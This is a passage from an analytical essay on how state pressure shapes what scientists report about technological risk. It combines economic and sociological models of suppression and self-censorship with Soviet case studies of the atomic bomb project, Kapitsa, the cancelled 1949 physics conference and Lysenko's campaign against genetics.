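# State pressure on scientists and what they report about technological risk

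## How state pressure can change a scientist's report

State pressure on scientists is any government act that makes a scientist's job, funding, freedom or safety depend on what they report. It matters especially for dangerous technologies, because the officials who apply the pressure often rely on the same scientists to tell them what a weapon, reactor or virus can do. Cases include the Soviet and German nuclear projects of the 1940s, the Chinese laboratories that first studied the COVID-19 virus and, more recently, AI researchers in China and the United States.

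Coercion, the strongest form of state pressure, threatens scientists with punishment, confinement or loss of livelihood. A security officer who mentions prison is using coercion, while a ministry that hints at a smoother grant renewal if a scientist removes a chapter is applying milder pressure. The state may in turn depend on particular scientists whom it cannot quickly replace, as Stalin's government depended on the physicists of its bomb project.

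Scientists under state pressure usually have two audiences. The upward report is what they tell the officials who control them, mostly in secret. Public disclosure is what they or their institutions tell colleagues, the press or the public. Scientists may also self-censor, which means withholding or softening a finding without an explicit order, to avoid a penalty they expect.

Sociologists use related terms. Martin (1996), in *Critics of pesticides*, uses "suppression" for non-violent methods such as censorship and dismissal, and "repression" for beatings and killings. Hess (2024), in *Scientists, censorship, and suppression*, applies "suppression" to any such action by a powerful industrial or governmental interest and lists the usual methods: orders not to speak, threats to jobs or funding, lawsuits, misconduct investigations, and public attacks on a scientist's methods or ethics. "State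 pressure" covers only actions by governments but, unlike "suppression", includes violence.

### Secrecy, confidentiality and error

Ordinary secrecy limits who may read a report without necessarily changing what it says. *Freedom of Speech in Government Science*, a 2008 essay by the bioethicist David Resnik in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how American agencies classify information that threatens national security and share it only with cleared people who need to know it. Companies similarly treat their research as a trade secret and have employees sign away control over publication. In both cases scientists are penalized for telling outsiders, whatever they found, whereas under state pressure the penalty depends on the finding. A rough test is whether the scientist would have suffered for the opposite finding. By this test, secrecy becomes a form of pressure when an agency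 classifies only the studies that contain bad news.

Resnik accepts some review of what government scientists publish. Internal peer review can catch errors, and a press office may want notice of an interview so that it can prepare a reply. He objects when reviewers block a manuscript for reasons unrelated to science. The same rule can serve either purpose, which makes real cases hard to judge. The climate scientist James Hansen accused NASA of screening his lectures and interviews to keep him quiet about global warming, and NASA replied that it reviewed every scientist's media interviews. In *Suppression and dissent in science*, Delborne (2016) recommends a test he takes from Martin, which asks whether the institution treated the dissenter differently from other scientists with similar records. Applying it to Hansen would mean comparing his treatment with that of similar NASA colleagues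 whose views the administration did not mind.

Resnik also thinks refusing a scientist funding is less serious than banning publication, because the scientist can look for money elsewhere. That is reasonable in a country with private universities and foundations, but not where the state is the only employer, so the definition of state pressure includes refusing funding.

The remaining alternative explanation is honest error, in which a scientist reports a wrong number that they believe is right. Only evidence of what the scientist believed can distinguish this from a lie.

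### Where a report changes, and in which direction

Pressure can enter at four points, the earliest of which is the choice of research question. Resnik notes that scientists who fear a clash with policy may give up some kinds of research, and Hess uses the term "undone science" for the gaps left when governments defund a field. Economic theory gives a reason to expect this. Pei (2015), in *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, studies an adviser who must spend resources to learn anything. An adviser who would withhold a finding has no reason to spend resources obtaining it.

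Pressure can also affect the result a scientist records, even if nobody fakes data, because much laboratory work involves judgement. Martin describes the career of Melvin Reuber, an American pathologist who examined slides of rodent tissue for tumours caused by pesticides. Reuber often diagnosed malignant tumours where industry scientists had diagnosed benign ones, and when he reviewed 18 rodent studies by the National Cancer Institute, he disagreed with 16. When competent scientists can differ that much over a slide, a nervous one can choose the convenient interpretation and partly believe it.

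The report sent upward may then differ from the record, and it may change again at each level as it moves up. Public disclosure comes last, and Hess calls completed work that never reaches the public "unseen science". Officials can also alter reports themselves. According to Resnik, members of the Bush administration rewrote Environmental Protection Agency reports on global warming.

At any of these points the distortion can concern risk or capability, and can go up or down. The motives differ:

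- Scientists understate risk because a warning can look like disloyalty or obstruction, and because it delays projects whose deadlines somebody has already promised to a superior.
- They overstate risk to protect themselves. If officials look for culprits after every accident, the safest file is one that contains a warning about everything. An alarming estimate can also attract money, or slow a programme its author dislikes.
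- Understating capability means deliberately telling the state that less can be built, or more slowly, than one believes. The motive may be moral, to keep a weapon from a ruler. It may also be the ordinary wish for an easy target, though a scientist who promises too little gives the state less reason to keep him.
- Overstating capability brings staff, funds and exemption from military service, and it increases the state's dependence on whoever made the promise.

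A scientist whose safety depends on the state needing him is safest when officials believe that his weapon is certain to work but is still some years away. He therefore has reason both to overstate what his institute will eventually deliver and to understate what it could deliver this year.

### When a warning pays

A small model with invented numbers helps show how fear, dependence and secrecy interact. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), the economist Konstantin Sonin wrote that "toy models" of this kind, like the models of the atom in school physics courses, give a rough idea of how something works but are often no use for precise forecasts.

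Suppose a scientist has found a possible fault and must decide whether to tell officials. Let *a* be the chance of punishment for the warning and *c* the cost of that punishment. Let *q* be the chance of a disaster, *b* the chance that, after a disaster, someone blames the scientist for having kept silent, and *F* the cost of that blame. A scientist who looks only to his own safety warns if

a·c < q·b·F

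Set c = 4, q = 0.05 and F = 25 throughout, in any unit of personal loss.

| Situation | a | b | Expected cost of warning (a·c) | Expected cost of silence (q·b·F) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaceable scientist | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.5 | silence |
| Scientist the state depends on | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | warning |
| The same, with tight secrecy | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.25 | silence |
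| Dependence that also shields from blame | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.4 | 0.1 | silence |

A replaceable scientist is much safer staying silent. Even if blame were certain (b = 1), the harm from silence would rise only to 1.25, still below the 2 for reporting. When officials depend on a scientist, reporting can become the safer choice, because they hesitate to jail someone they need, which lowers *a*. Secrecy can make silence safer again by lowering *b*. If few people know who saw the test results, and the accident itself stays secret, an inquiry is less likely to reach the scientist who said nothing. With these numbers, the protected scientist keeps quiet once *b* drops below 0.32.

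The bottom row of the table shows why a state's dependence on a scientist may not stop pressure from changing his report. A state that needs him too much to punish him for speaking may be equally unable to punish him for silence. If the chances of both punishments fall by the same factor, the dependence doesn't change what he reports.

Punishing silence more harshly would make the replaceable scientist report only if the penalty, *F*, exceeded 100, four times its starting value. A penalty that large would also give everyone a reason to report tiny risks, so the state would receive many empty warnings along with the useful ones.

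The model leaves out conscience, a serious omission. The pain a scientist would feel at staying silent belongs on the right-hand side, and if it exceeds 1.5, even the replaceable scientist speaks. The model also treats *a* as a known number, but in practice it is a belief that scientists form by watching what happens to other people. Martin observes that the most common methods of inhibiting dissent target potential dissenters rather than people who have already spoken. Resnik similarly notes that restrictions on one prominent scientist change how less well-known scientists behave. A single visible punishment can therefore raise *a* across a whole profession, so the government may never need to punish anyone else.

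### What officials can infer from silence

Imagine 100 reactors, 20 of which have a hidden fault, and suppose that scientists never raise a false alarm. If they report 90% of faults, officials hear about 18. Of the 82 reactors that nobody has complained about, 2 are faulty, or 2.4%. If fear cuts reporting to 30%, officials hear about 6, and 14 of the remaining 94 are faulty, or 14.9%. In general, with a prior chance *p* of a fault and a reporting rate *r*, the chance of a fault given silence is

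p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)]

At r = 0 this returns the original 20%, and silence carries no information at all.

Officials who misjudge *r* are in the most danger. If they think their scientists speak freely, they will underestimate the risk, putting it at a sixth of its true value. Officials who estimate *r* correctly can correct the average, but they still can't tell which 14 of the 94 reactors to shut down.

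Officials might demand proof that a technology is sound instead of waiting for warnings. The economist Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* credits Grossman and Milgrom, both writing in 1981, with a family of models in which people can withhold evidence but cannot lie. In the simplest of these models, withholding evidence does not work, because anyone with good evidence shows it and the audience therefore treats silence as bad news. This helps a government only if officials know that the scientist ran the test and the scientist cannot fake the result. Pressure undermines the first condition, since frightened scientists may prefer not to run the test.

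Another remedy is a second source of information. Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*, argue that a large authoritarian state needs some uncensored information from independent institutions. Without it, the central government depends entirely on what regional bureaucrats or the security services choose to report, and they can use that position for their own ends. The argument is theoretical and draws on earlier work on Russia and China, and the paper does not measure the loss. It does imply that a government that silences public disclosure also loses a check on its own secret reports.

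### Cheap talk, loyal advisers and hidden views

Three bodies of theory explain why advice to the powerful goes wrong, and they locate the trouble in different places.

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) show how a conflict of interest can make a report less precise. In their model, a sender observes a quantity and sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. The sender can send any message without penalty and the receiver cannot check it, a situation economists now call cheap talk. In equilibrium, the sender reports only which of several ranges the quantity falls in, never its exact value.

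Lecture slides from Columbia University give the standard example. The true danger *m* is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. The scientist wants a response of strength *m*. The minister wants *m + d*, perhaps because a stronger response includes a search for culprits. If the minister believed exact figures, the scientist would report *m − d* to get a response of *m*. The minister would recognize this and correct for it, so the exact figures would lose their meaning.

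The scientist may still report honestly in broad grades. Suppose he says only "minor" or "serious", and the minister responds to each word with the average danger it covers, plus *d*. The scientist will use the words honestly if he likes both responses equally when the danger is exactly at the boundary between them, which must therefore be at 1/2 + 2*d*. With *d* = 0.1 the boundary is 0.7, so "minor" covers everything from no danger to a rather grave one. With *d* = 0.05 three grades become possible, with boundaries near 0.53 and 0.87. Once *d* reaches 0.25, no boundary fits inside the range, so the scientist gives the same report whatever he has seen and the minister learns nothing.

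So information can be lost even when the sender says nothing false. Crawford and Sobel also show, under some further assumptions, that the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences get closer, and that before the sender has learned anything, both sides would prefer the most detailed code available. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in Crawford and Sobel's proof and corrected them, but the theorem still holds.

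The theory needs some overlap of interest between the scientist and the minister. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the contrasting case of a job applicant who tells an employer that he is a good worker. Good and bad applicants both want the employer to believe this, so the employer learns nothing from the claim. The same is true of a scientist who wants the minister reassured no matter how large the risk is. The model also assumes that sending a message does not in itself harm the sender, so it fits mild pressure better than coercion, where a particular message can send its author to prison.

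In "Dictators and Their Viziers", Georgy Egorov and Sonin examine whom rulers choose as advisers. A competent vizier can judge which plots against the ruler are likely to succeed, and so when treason would benefit him, which makes a mediocre vizier safer to keep. Weak rulers therefore trade competence for loyalty. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach calls this the first model of that trade-off in autocracies. Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, bases a later model on what subordinates can expect if they leave or the ruler falls.

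The theory that rulers who fear a coup prefer loyal subordinates to competent ones applies only indirectly to scientists, since a reactor physicist is unlikely to lead a coup. It applies more directly to the administrators between the laboratory and the ruler, who decide how much of a warning to pass up and may not understand it. If only a handful of people can design a device, the ruler cannot replace them with loyal but less able people without losing the device.

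Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, turns to what people hide from one another. He set out to explain why revolutions surprise everybody. Each person has a private preference *x*, the one he would express in a secret ballot, and a public preference *y*, the one he declares. He chooses *y* to maximise

V = R(y) + N(y | x)

where *R* is the benefit to his reputation and *N* the satisfaction of integrity, which shrinks as *y* moves away from *x*. Declaring a preference one does not hold is preference falsification. The reputational reward for joining a side grows with the size of that side, so each person has a threshold: he will speak once enough others do.

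Suppose all ten people in a laboratory know about a fault. One will speak unprompted, another will speak if at least one person already has, another if two have, and so on up to nine. Once the first person speaks, all the others follow. But if the second person were slightly more timid and waited for two others to speak, only the first would speak. An inspector would then find one person who looked like a crank and nine who seemed satisfied, even though all ten held the same private opinions as before.

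Kuran's evidence comes from politics. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study found his position very secure. In the spring of 1978, Khomeini was predicting the Shah's fall in public but told close associates that the Shah would survive. *Now out of Never*, on the East European revolutions of 1989, goes further and argues that people who hid their dislike of their governments misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of an uprising. Kuran later used the term "knowledge falsification" for misrepresenting what one knows, which is closer to the scientist's case.

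Kuran assumes that individuals ignore the effect of their own choice on the outcome because each is one among millions, but this assumption applies poorly to scientists. A scientist may be one of five people who know about a fault, and a single warning might stop the machine. That gives scientists a motive to speak that Kuran's citizens lack. With so few people aware of the fault, the police can also easily work out who spoke.

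### What counts as evidence

The best evidence of distortion is a private record that contradicts a report the scientist made at the same time. A notebook, diary or secret memorandum can show that the scientist believed one thing and reported another, which rules out honest error. Such records can mislead, though, because people who expect a search write their diaries with the searcher in mind, and people who write memoirs after a regime has fallen tend to exaggerate their own courage.

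Comparing what happened before and after the pressure gives weaker evidence, but it is more often possible. In Reuber's case, his director, Michael Hanna, rated him outstanding and raised his salary in 1980. On 31 January 1981 a toxicologist in California's agriculture department complained to the National Cancer Institute that Reuber's work was damaging the state's pesticide programme. On 25 March Hanna told Reuber that he was preparing a severe reprimand. Earlier complaints had brought no such response, and the sequence became clear only when Reuber went to court. The timing strongly suggests pressure. But Hanna also cited breaches of the rules, and Reuber admitted that he had skipped the centre's internal review of his research on the pesticide malathion because he expected a hostile one. An investigator would need to know how Hanna treated colleagues who broke the same rules on less sensitive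 subjects to separate the two explanations.

Comparisons across many scientists would be better still, but they are scarce. Martin concedes that no controlled, systematic studies had tested whether cases like Reuber's were typical. Hess attempted a more systematic comparison, but his set of cases is small, and his 13 background conditions and 25 outcomes can form up to 325 pairings, some of which will look strong by chance. He also studied only scientists who fought back, which leaves out those who gave in and whose reports changed most.

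A wrecked reactor shows that a fault existed, and a successful test shows that a weapon was possible, but historians must match this physical proof with dated records to establish what anyone knew beforehand. They also need care where physical proof is absent because, as Delborne warns, a claim is not right merely because someone powerful suppressed it. Understated risks are likely to be over-represented among the cases that historians can document, because disasters lead to inquiries and opened archives, while a danger that scientists exaggerated and that never arrived seldom gets an inquiry.

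## Soviet physicists and geneticists under Stalin

In the 1940s Soviet critics attacked both genetics and modern physics as "idealist", a Marxist term of abuse for theories that seem to make the world depend on the mind. In August 1948 geneticists lost their laboratories and the right to teach their subject. Seven months later officials cancelled a conference at which leading physicists expected similar treatment. The two cases are unusually close to a controlled comparison because the ruler and the official philosophy were the same. The obvious difference is that Stalin wanted an atomic bomb and needed physicists to build it.

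### How Beria ran the bomb project

Stalin gave the bomb top priority on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. He put Lavrenty Beria, the long-time head of the secret police, in charge of a nine-man Special Committee. Its only scientists were Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, and Pyotr Kapitsa, a specialist in low temperatures. The historian David Holloway says in *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018) that the project employed over 600,000 people by 1951, most of them miners, prospectors and builders.

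Every nuclear plant had a secret police official, known as "Beria's representative", who acted as a kind of deputy director and watched everyone else. At a banquet in the late 1940s, one of them told Yulii Khariton, the head of the weapons laboratory, that he received many letters about Khariton but didn't believe any of them. Khariton was Jewish, had earned his doctorate in Cambridge and had a mother living in Jerusalem, so the police could easily have built a case against him if the bomb had failed.

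The project was also compartmentalized. Kurchatov read what Soviet spies sent from Britain and the United States, but he could share it with very few colleagues. Many colleagues assumed that another Soviet group was working on the same problems, and they admired Kurchatov's intuition. As Holloway explains in the Cold War International History Project's *Soviet Nuclear History* (1994), Kurchatov's reports on the intelligence later revealed that this intuition rested on detailed knowledge of the American project. Because of the secrecy, few scientists knew enough to contradict what Kurchatov told Beria.

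Beria knew no physics, but he could compare his scientists' proposals with the stolen material. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, had supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and Kurchatov and Khariton chose to copy it because they were under pressure to finish quickly. In 1948 the project set up two groups to work on the hydrogen bomb. Yakov Zeldovich's group received Fuchs's information about the American design, while Igor Tamm's group, which included Andrei Sakharov, did not. *Piotr Kapitza and Stalin's government* (Kozhevnikov, 1991) describes giving two groups similar tasks and comparing their results as a general practice, and suggests that Beria may have used it to keep scientists dependent on the centre. The practice was expensive, but it succeeded here, because Sakharov, without the stolen design, thought of the one that became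 the first Soviet hydrogen bomb. The American idea that Fuchs had passed on did not lead to a working bomb, and Soviet physicists gave it up only in early 1954, according to *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (Holloway, 1996).

Beria's personal checks were cruder. When Kurchatov started the first experimental reactor in December 1946, Beria asked how he could be sure it was working. At the plutonium plant, Beria asked the physicist Anatoly Alexandrov how he knew the metal in front of him was plutonium. Alexandrov invited him to feel its warmth, and Beria objected that somebody could have heated it. After the first Soviet bomb test, Beria drove to see Mikhail Meshcheryakov, who had watched an American test in 1946, and asked whether the explosion had looked the same.

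Stalin offered scientists large rewards. He received Kurchatov for about an hour on the evening of 25 January 1946, with Beria and the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, present. Kurchatov (1946), in *Handwritten notes by Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program*, recorded Stalin's wish to work "on a Russian scale" without looking for the cheapest methods. Stalin thought that scientists were too modest to notice how badly they lived. He said the state could let several thousand people live well and several thousand more live "better than very well", with their own dachas and cars. The conversation also included doubts about whether Kapitsa and three other physicists, among them Sergei Vavilov, the president of the Academy of Sciences, were working for the good of the country. Kurchatov did not write down who raised those doubts. His notes begin with Stalin's great love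 for Russia and for Lenin. This suggests that he expected someone else to read them, so they are better evidence of what Stalin offered than of what Kurchatov thought about it.

How directly Beria threatened the physicists is less clear. They later told a story that he drew up a list of punishments in case the first test failed, and that after it succeeded he crossed out "execution" and wrote in "Hero of Socialist Labour". Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that nobody had found such a list and that he didn't believe the story, though it shows what the scientists feared. Sakharov remembered that Beria treated scientists with respect. A physicist could decline to join the project, as Sakharov did more than once before 1948, as long as he did not criticise it in public.

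### What Kapitsa's complaints cost him

In 1934, after thirteen years of working in Cambridge, Kapitsa went home for a visit, and the Soviet government barred him from leaving. It then built him an institute in Moscow. He wrote to Stalin often and bluntly, and during the war the government put him in charge of a department because of his method of making liquid oxygen.

On 3 October 1945 Kapitsa complained to Stalin that Beria was rude to scientists, and asked to leave his administrative posts, including the bomb project. He wrote again on 25 November, criticising in detail how Beria ran the project. He argued that it was short of materials and specialists, that it should concentrate on one route to the bomb, and that scientists should countersign administrators' orders. He compared Beria to a conductor who held the baton but could not read the score. In a postscript he asked Stalin to show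 Beria the letter, so that nobody would take it for a secret denunciation.

Later accounts claimed that Kapitsa refused on moral grounds to build the bomb. Kozhevnikov doubts this, and Kapitsa's letters support him. Kapitsa wrote that he felt responsible for the whole project but had no power to do things his way, which sounds more like a bid for power than a resignation. He also disagreed with most of the committee, probably including other physicists. He repeated a common criticism of Kurchatov when he said that leaders should be chosen for what they had accomplished rather than what they promised.

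Stalin released Kapitsa from the bomb project in December 1945. The heavier punishment came in 1946, through a technical review of his oxygen machinery. On 23 April a state commission approved his latest device and found only minor defects. In May the government widened the review to cover all his department's work, and added two ministers and three engineers whom Kapitsa regarded as his scientific opponents. The enlarged commission, which had not invited Kapitsa to its meetings, reported on 14 June that German machines were much more economical. By the end of August he had lost his department and his institute.

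The second commission had a broader task than the first, so the two reports are not strictly comparable. Still, the verdict went from favourable to damning within eight weeks, after the government had changed the reviewers. After Stalin's death, the condemned method came into wide use in the Soviet Union and abroad. Kozhevnikov found strong circumstantial evidence that Beria was behind Kapitsa's fall, but no document that proves it.

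Kapitsa moved to his country house, where he continued to do small experiments. Nuremberg Media's *Soviet Physicist Pyotr Kapitsa Arrested* (2021) repeats a story, credited only to "some sources", that Stalin allowed Beria to dismiss Kapitsa but not to harm him. The title exaggerates, since he held university chairs for most of the time until January 1950, when he lost the last one after missing the official celebrations of Stalin's seventieth birthday. The state could build a bomb without Kapitsa, and he lost his career for his frankness but was not killed.

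### How accurate were the reports to Stalin?

Kurchatov first promised a bomb for 1947, but Beria later had to tell Stalin that the project could not meet its deadlines. The test took place on 29 August 1949, well behind schedule but still early enough to shock American officials.

The original date looks very optimistic in hindsight. Reed and Kramish (1996), in *Trinity at Dubna*, report that the United States took 31 months to get from its first chain reaction to its first explosion, and the Soviet Union took 32. Kurchatov's first reactor started on 25 December 1946, so a bomb in 1947 would have required him to do in a year what had taken the Americans 31 months. In August 1945, Soviet officials also did not know where they would find enough uranium.

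A private estimate by Kurchatov that contradicted his official one would show that he knowingly promised too much. Without one, it is safer to conclude, as Holloway does, that he was too optimistic. Kurchatov had a reason to promise an early date, since it would please Stalin and keep the project funded. But large projects often run late without anyone lying, and some of the dates may not have been his own. Participants at a 1996 conference in Dubna, near Moscow, recalled that the project set milestones for Stalin's birthday or another Soviet anniversary, whether or not the data would be ready.

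The forecasts for plutonium were less accurate. Plutonium forms inside a reactor's uranium fuel, and chemists must then separate it from intensely radioactive waste. The Radium Institute expected the process it had designed to purify the plutonium by a factor of a million. The actual factor was 860, and chemists had to redesign the whole process with university laboratory equipment.

The production reactor, at Mayak in the Urals, also broke down. Holloway recalled in his interview that it was closed for a year, but the dates given by Reed and Kramish are too close together for that. The reactor started on 10 June 1948, and the chemists received the first irradiated fuel on 22 December. They had 8.7 grams of plutonium metal by the end of March 1949 and enough for a bomb by the end of June.

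The reports that reached Stalin overstated what the atomic bomb project could deliver, and the date they gave for the bomb was roughly two years too early. Beria found out about the errors fairly quickly because he could check whether the plutonium had arrived.

The danger to workers was much easier to ignore. After an explosion at Mayak, Liya Sokhina, a young chemist there, cleaned up plutonium oxide with a broom and a bag, without a mask or gloves. She later recalled typical doses of 100 rad a year, about fifty times the average annual limit that international guidelines now recommend for radiation workers. Many of her colleagues died in the 1950s. The doctors on site knew that people were falling ill, but the deadlines were only for producing plutonium.

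The public learned nothing about any of this. Moscow didn't even announce its successful test until President Truman revealed it three weeks later.

### The physics conference that never met

The attack on physics began while the bomb project was struggling to make its plutonium. Critics objected that relativity and quantum mechanics, the theory of atoms and particles, contradicted Marxist materialism. In *President of Stalin's Academy*, Kojevnikov (1996; the same historian, under another spelling of his name) concedes that they had a point about the philosophy, since defenders had to work hard to make either theory look materialist. But he thinks the main quarrel was about institutions. Physicists at Moscow University resented the Academy of Sciences for its control of journals, money and privileges, and they saw an opportunity after the geneticists' defeat in August 1948.

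In November the minister of higher education, Sergei Kaftanov, and the Academy's president, Sergei Vavilov, drafted a request to the Party leadership for a conference on idealism in physics. Vavilov's involvement is surprising because he had defended modern physics for years. Kojevnikov points out that Vavilov added the Academy to the ministry's plan, probably so that his side would have a voice. The Party approved the conference for 21–26 March 1949, with a harmless title about the state of physics and the training of specialists.

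The organising committee met 41 times over three months, and the tone became harsher. Some participants wanted to do to physics what had been done to genetics. A campaign against "cosmopolitans", most of them Jewish, peaked at the end of January with an editorial in *Pravda*, and the university physicists took it up too. The accused included Abram Ioffe, who had taught many of the bomb physicists, and the theorist Lev Landau, who was working on the bomb himself.

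Four drafts of Vavilov's main speech survive. In the earliest, he named no Soviet physicist and complained only that Russian editions of Western physics books lacked notes on the authors' philosophical errors. He made the speech more aggressive after committee members demanded it. Few sources show so clearly how pressure can change a scientist's words, although this was a political speech rather than a research report.

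The conference was then postponed and never rescheduled. Kozhevnikov thinks Kurchatov probably intervened. In a story told by Igor Golovin, Kurchatov's deputy in the 1950s, Beria suggested purging quantum mechanics and relativity, Kurchatov answered that the bomb depended on both, and Beria took the matter to Stalin. The timing makes this plausible, since the chemists were just producing their first plutonium metal and the test was five months away.

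The most famous line in the story is Stalin's alleged reply to Beria: "Leave them in peace. We can always shoot them later." It is best known from Holloway's 1994 book *Stalin and the Bomb*. In that account, leading physicists asked Beria to stop the conference, and Beria said he would have to consult Stalin. The remark would have had to pass from Stalin to Beria, and from Beria to at least one physicist, before it reached a historian. No known document from 1949 records it. In Golovin's version, the conversation began with Beria proposing a purge, not with physicists asking for protection. The quotation is too neat and too distant from its supposed speaker to be used as evidence of what Stalin said. It is much more likely that somebody near the top stopped the conference for the sake of the bomb.

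Vizgin (1999), in *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism*, argues that physicists deliberately used the bomb as a shield and so saved physics from the fate of biology.

### Lysenko, Vavilov and the farm questionnaires

The agronomist Trofim Lysenko became famous around 1930 for promoting vernalisation, the soaking and chilling of seed before sowing. Chilling does change when some cereals flower, but Lysenko made the much larger claim that farms could use vernalisation to raise harvests across the country.

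Lysenko gathered much of his evidence by questionnaire. Collective farms sowed some treated and some untreated seed, then reported the yields to his institute in Odessa. The totals were impressive, but the experiment was poor because the two plots could differ in soil, sowing date or care, and farm managers knew which answer their superiors wanted. A bad harvest could lead to a charge of sabotage, so a manager whose treated plot had failed had good reason to adjust the figure or leave the form blank.

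Missing replies alone can make an ineffective treatment appear to raise yields. Suppose vernalisation has no effect, but by chance 50 farms harvest 100 kilograms per hectare more from their treated plots than from their untreated ones, and another 50 harvest 100 kilograms less. The average difference is zero. If 40 of the farms with losses don't reply, the other 60 report an average gain of about 67 kilograms per hectare, even though every reply is truthful.

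In 1936 the plant breeder Pyotr Konstantinov and two colleagues checked Lysenko's claims against trials at experimental stations and found that his methods had almost no benefit on average. Lysenko still became president of the agricultural academy in 1938.

Nikolai Vavilov, the elder brother of the physicist Sergei, was the country's leading plant geneticist. He had collected seeds on several continents to breed better crops. He encouraged Lysenko at first, but by the late 1930s he was openly defending genetics against him. The secret police arrested Vavilov in August 1940, during a collecting trip in western Ukraine. A court sentenced him to death in July 1941 on charges of spying and sabotaging agriculture. The authorities later reduced the sentence to twenty years, but he died in prison in Saratov in January 1943, after prolonged starvation. Lysenko took over his post as director of the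 Academy of Sciences' Institute of Genetics.

Lysenko's final victory was less certain than it looks now. As Kojevnikov describes, geneticists used a Party campaign for "creative disputes" to criticise him in 1947 and 1948, with unofficial encouragement from Party propaganda officials. The Academy of Sciences approved a second genetics institute outside his control. In April 1948 Yuri Zhdanov, the Party official responsible for science, criticised him in public. Lysenko could not easily complain about criticism from below, so he wrote to Stalin to complain about Zhdanov, who then had to recant.

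Lysenko then secretly prepared a session of his agricultural academy for August 1948, so most of his critics did not attend. He told the delegates that the Party's Central Committee had approved his report. This ended the argument, because Party custom forbade debate once the leadership had decided. Later that month, five years after his brother's death, Sergei Vavilov had to preside over the Academy of Sciences' meeting of repentance. He criticised the Academy for having stayed neutral, but managed to give the post of biology secretary to someone other than Lysenko.

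### Hereditary damage from radiation

Hermann Muller, who showed in 1927 that X-rays cause mutations in fruit flies, worked in Nikolai Vavilov's institute from 1933 to 1937, so the Soviet Union had people who knew how to measure inherited radiation damage. The ban removed them from their laboratories two months after the Mayak reactor started, just as thousands of workers began to receive large doses.

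Lysenko's followers denied that genes in the chromosomes were the basis of heredity. The central question of radiation genetics, how many new mutations a given dose causes, hardly made sense without genes. In August 1948 the Academy closed the laboratory of Nikolai Dubinin, one of its leading geneticists, who spent the next several years studying birds.

Some expertise survived inside the nuclear project. Soviet police arrested the geneticist Nikolai Timofeev-Ressovsky in Berlin in 1945 and sent him to a labour camp. In 1947 officials moved him to a secret laboratory in the Urals, where, as a prisoner, he led research on the biological effects of radiation. He remained there until 1955. The state needed his knowledge and was willing to ignore official biology to get it, as long as he worked in a closed facility.

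Secret laboratories were a poor substitute for an open field. They could advise the officials who ran them, but outside scientists could not check their results, and universities could not teach from them. After Stalin's death, this protection for geneticists became more open. Dubinin received a laboratory of radiation genetics within an institute of biophysics in 1956, and Kurchatov's atomic institute opened a radiobiology department where geneticists could work in 1958. At about the same time, Sakharov drew on genetics to estimate the harm from fallout. Lysenko kept his own institute until 1965.

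The ban on genetics made geneticists less likely to write warnings about radiation, though no one can say exactly what the country failed to learn as a result. The ban did not cause the exposures at Mayak, and managers who ignored radiation sickness might well have ignored a geneticist's warning too.

### Did dependence make the difference?

Ideology is the weakest rival explanation. People used it to attack their rivals, but it doesn't explain who won. Physics was at least as exposed to the charge of idealism as genetics, and Stalin did not apply doctrine consistently. When he edited Lysenko's report for the August session, he mocked the claim that all science has a class character, asking in the margin about mathematics. Kojevnikov contrasts genetics with linguistics, where in 1950 Stalin personally helped to overthrow a supposedly revolutionary Soviet theory of language in favour of traditional,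 international scholarship.

Lysenko's access to Stalin explains much more. He was losing in the spring of 1948, until one letter to Stalin reversed the result. The university physicists had friends in a ministry but nobody of comparable standing with Stalin. A physicist with Lysenko's talent for politics could quite possibly have done serious damage, regardless of the bomb. No such physicist appeared, so the sources cannot rule this out.

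The state needed grain at least as badly as it needed a bomb, so need alone can't have protected scientists. Stalin also had to believe that he could not replace them. Lysenko offered him an alternative to the geneticists and promised faster results, but nobody in the Moscow University faction could credibly offer a bomb built without quantum mechanics.

Stalin depended on physicists partly because nobody could fake a bomb test. Harvests varied with the weather, and hundreds of officials handled the figures before they reached Moscow, so Lysenko could fail for years and still report success. A physicist who promised too much would have had no working bomb to test, and Stalin would have found him out much sooner.

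Landau's case offers some evidence from within physics as well. The secret police arrested him in 1938, before anyone was building a bomb, and he spent a year in prison until Kapitsa obtained his release. In 1949 he was among the physicists facing denunciation, but he kept his position. This fits the argument that physicists were protected because the state depended on them for the bomb, though the mass arrests of the late 1930s had ended by then, which could also explain the difference.

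The best single case is Lev Altshuler, a physicist at Khariton's weapons laboratory who openly defended genetics and criticised Lysenko. A Party group came to investigate him. Khariton told Beria that the laboratory needed Altshuler, Beria asked whether it really did, and Altshuler stayed. Geneticists across the country were losing their jobs for the same opinion. Altshuler was less of a threat to Lysenko than a working geneticist would have been, but Khariton defended him only as useful to the laboratory, without arguing that he was right about genetics.

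The protection Stalin gave nuclear physicists did little for anyone trying to warn about radiation. A test showed immediately whether a bomb worked, but inherited damage from radiation could take generations to appear. By 1948, Stalin had silenced most of the people who knew how to look for it.

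## The Soviet physicists' warning of 1954

A year after Stalin died, four leading scientists of the Soviet bomb project told the country's new leaders that nuclear war could end all life on Earth. Igor Kurchatov was still the project's scientific director. Abram Alikhanov had built its first heavy-water reactor, Isaak Kikoin was in charge of separating uranium isotopes, and Alexander Vinogradov directed the science at the plant that made plutonium metal for weapons.

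The physicists wrote their warning in March 1954 as an article for publication, but it never appeared. Yuri Smirnov, a researcher at Moscow's Kurchatov Institute, and the historian Vladislav Zubok quote it from the Communist Party's archives in *Nuclear Weapons After Stalin's Death*, published in a Wilson Center bulletin in 1994.

### The draft article

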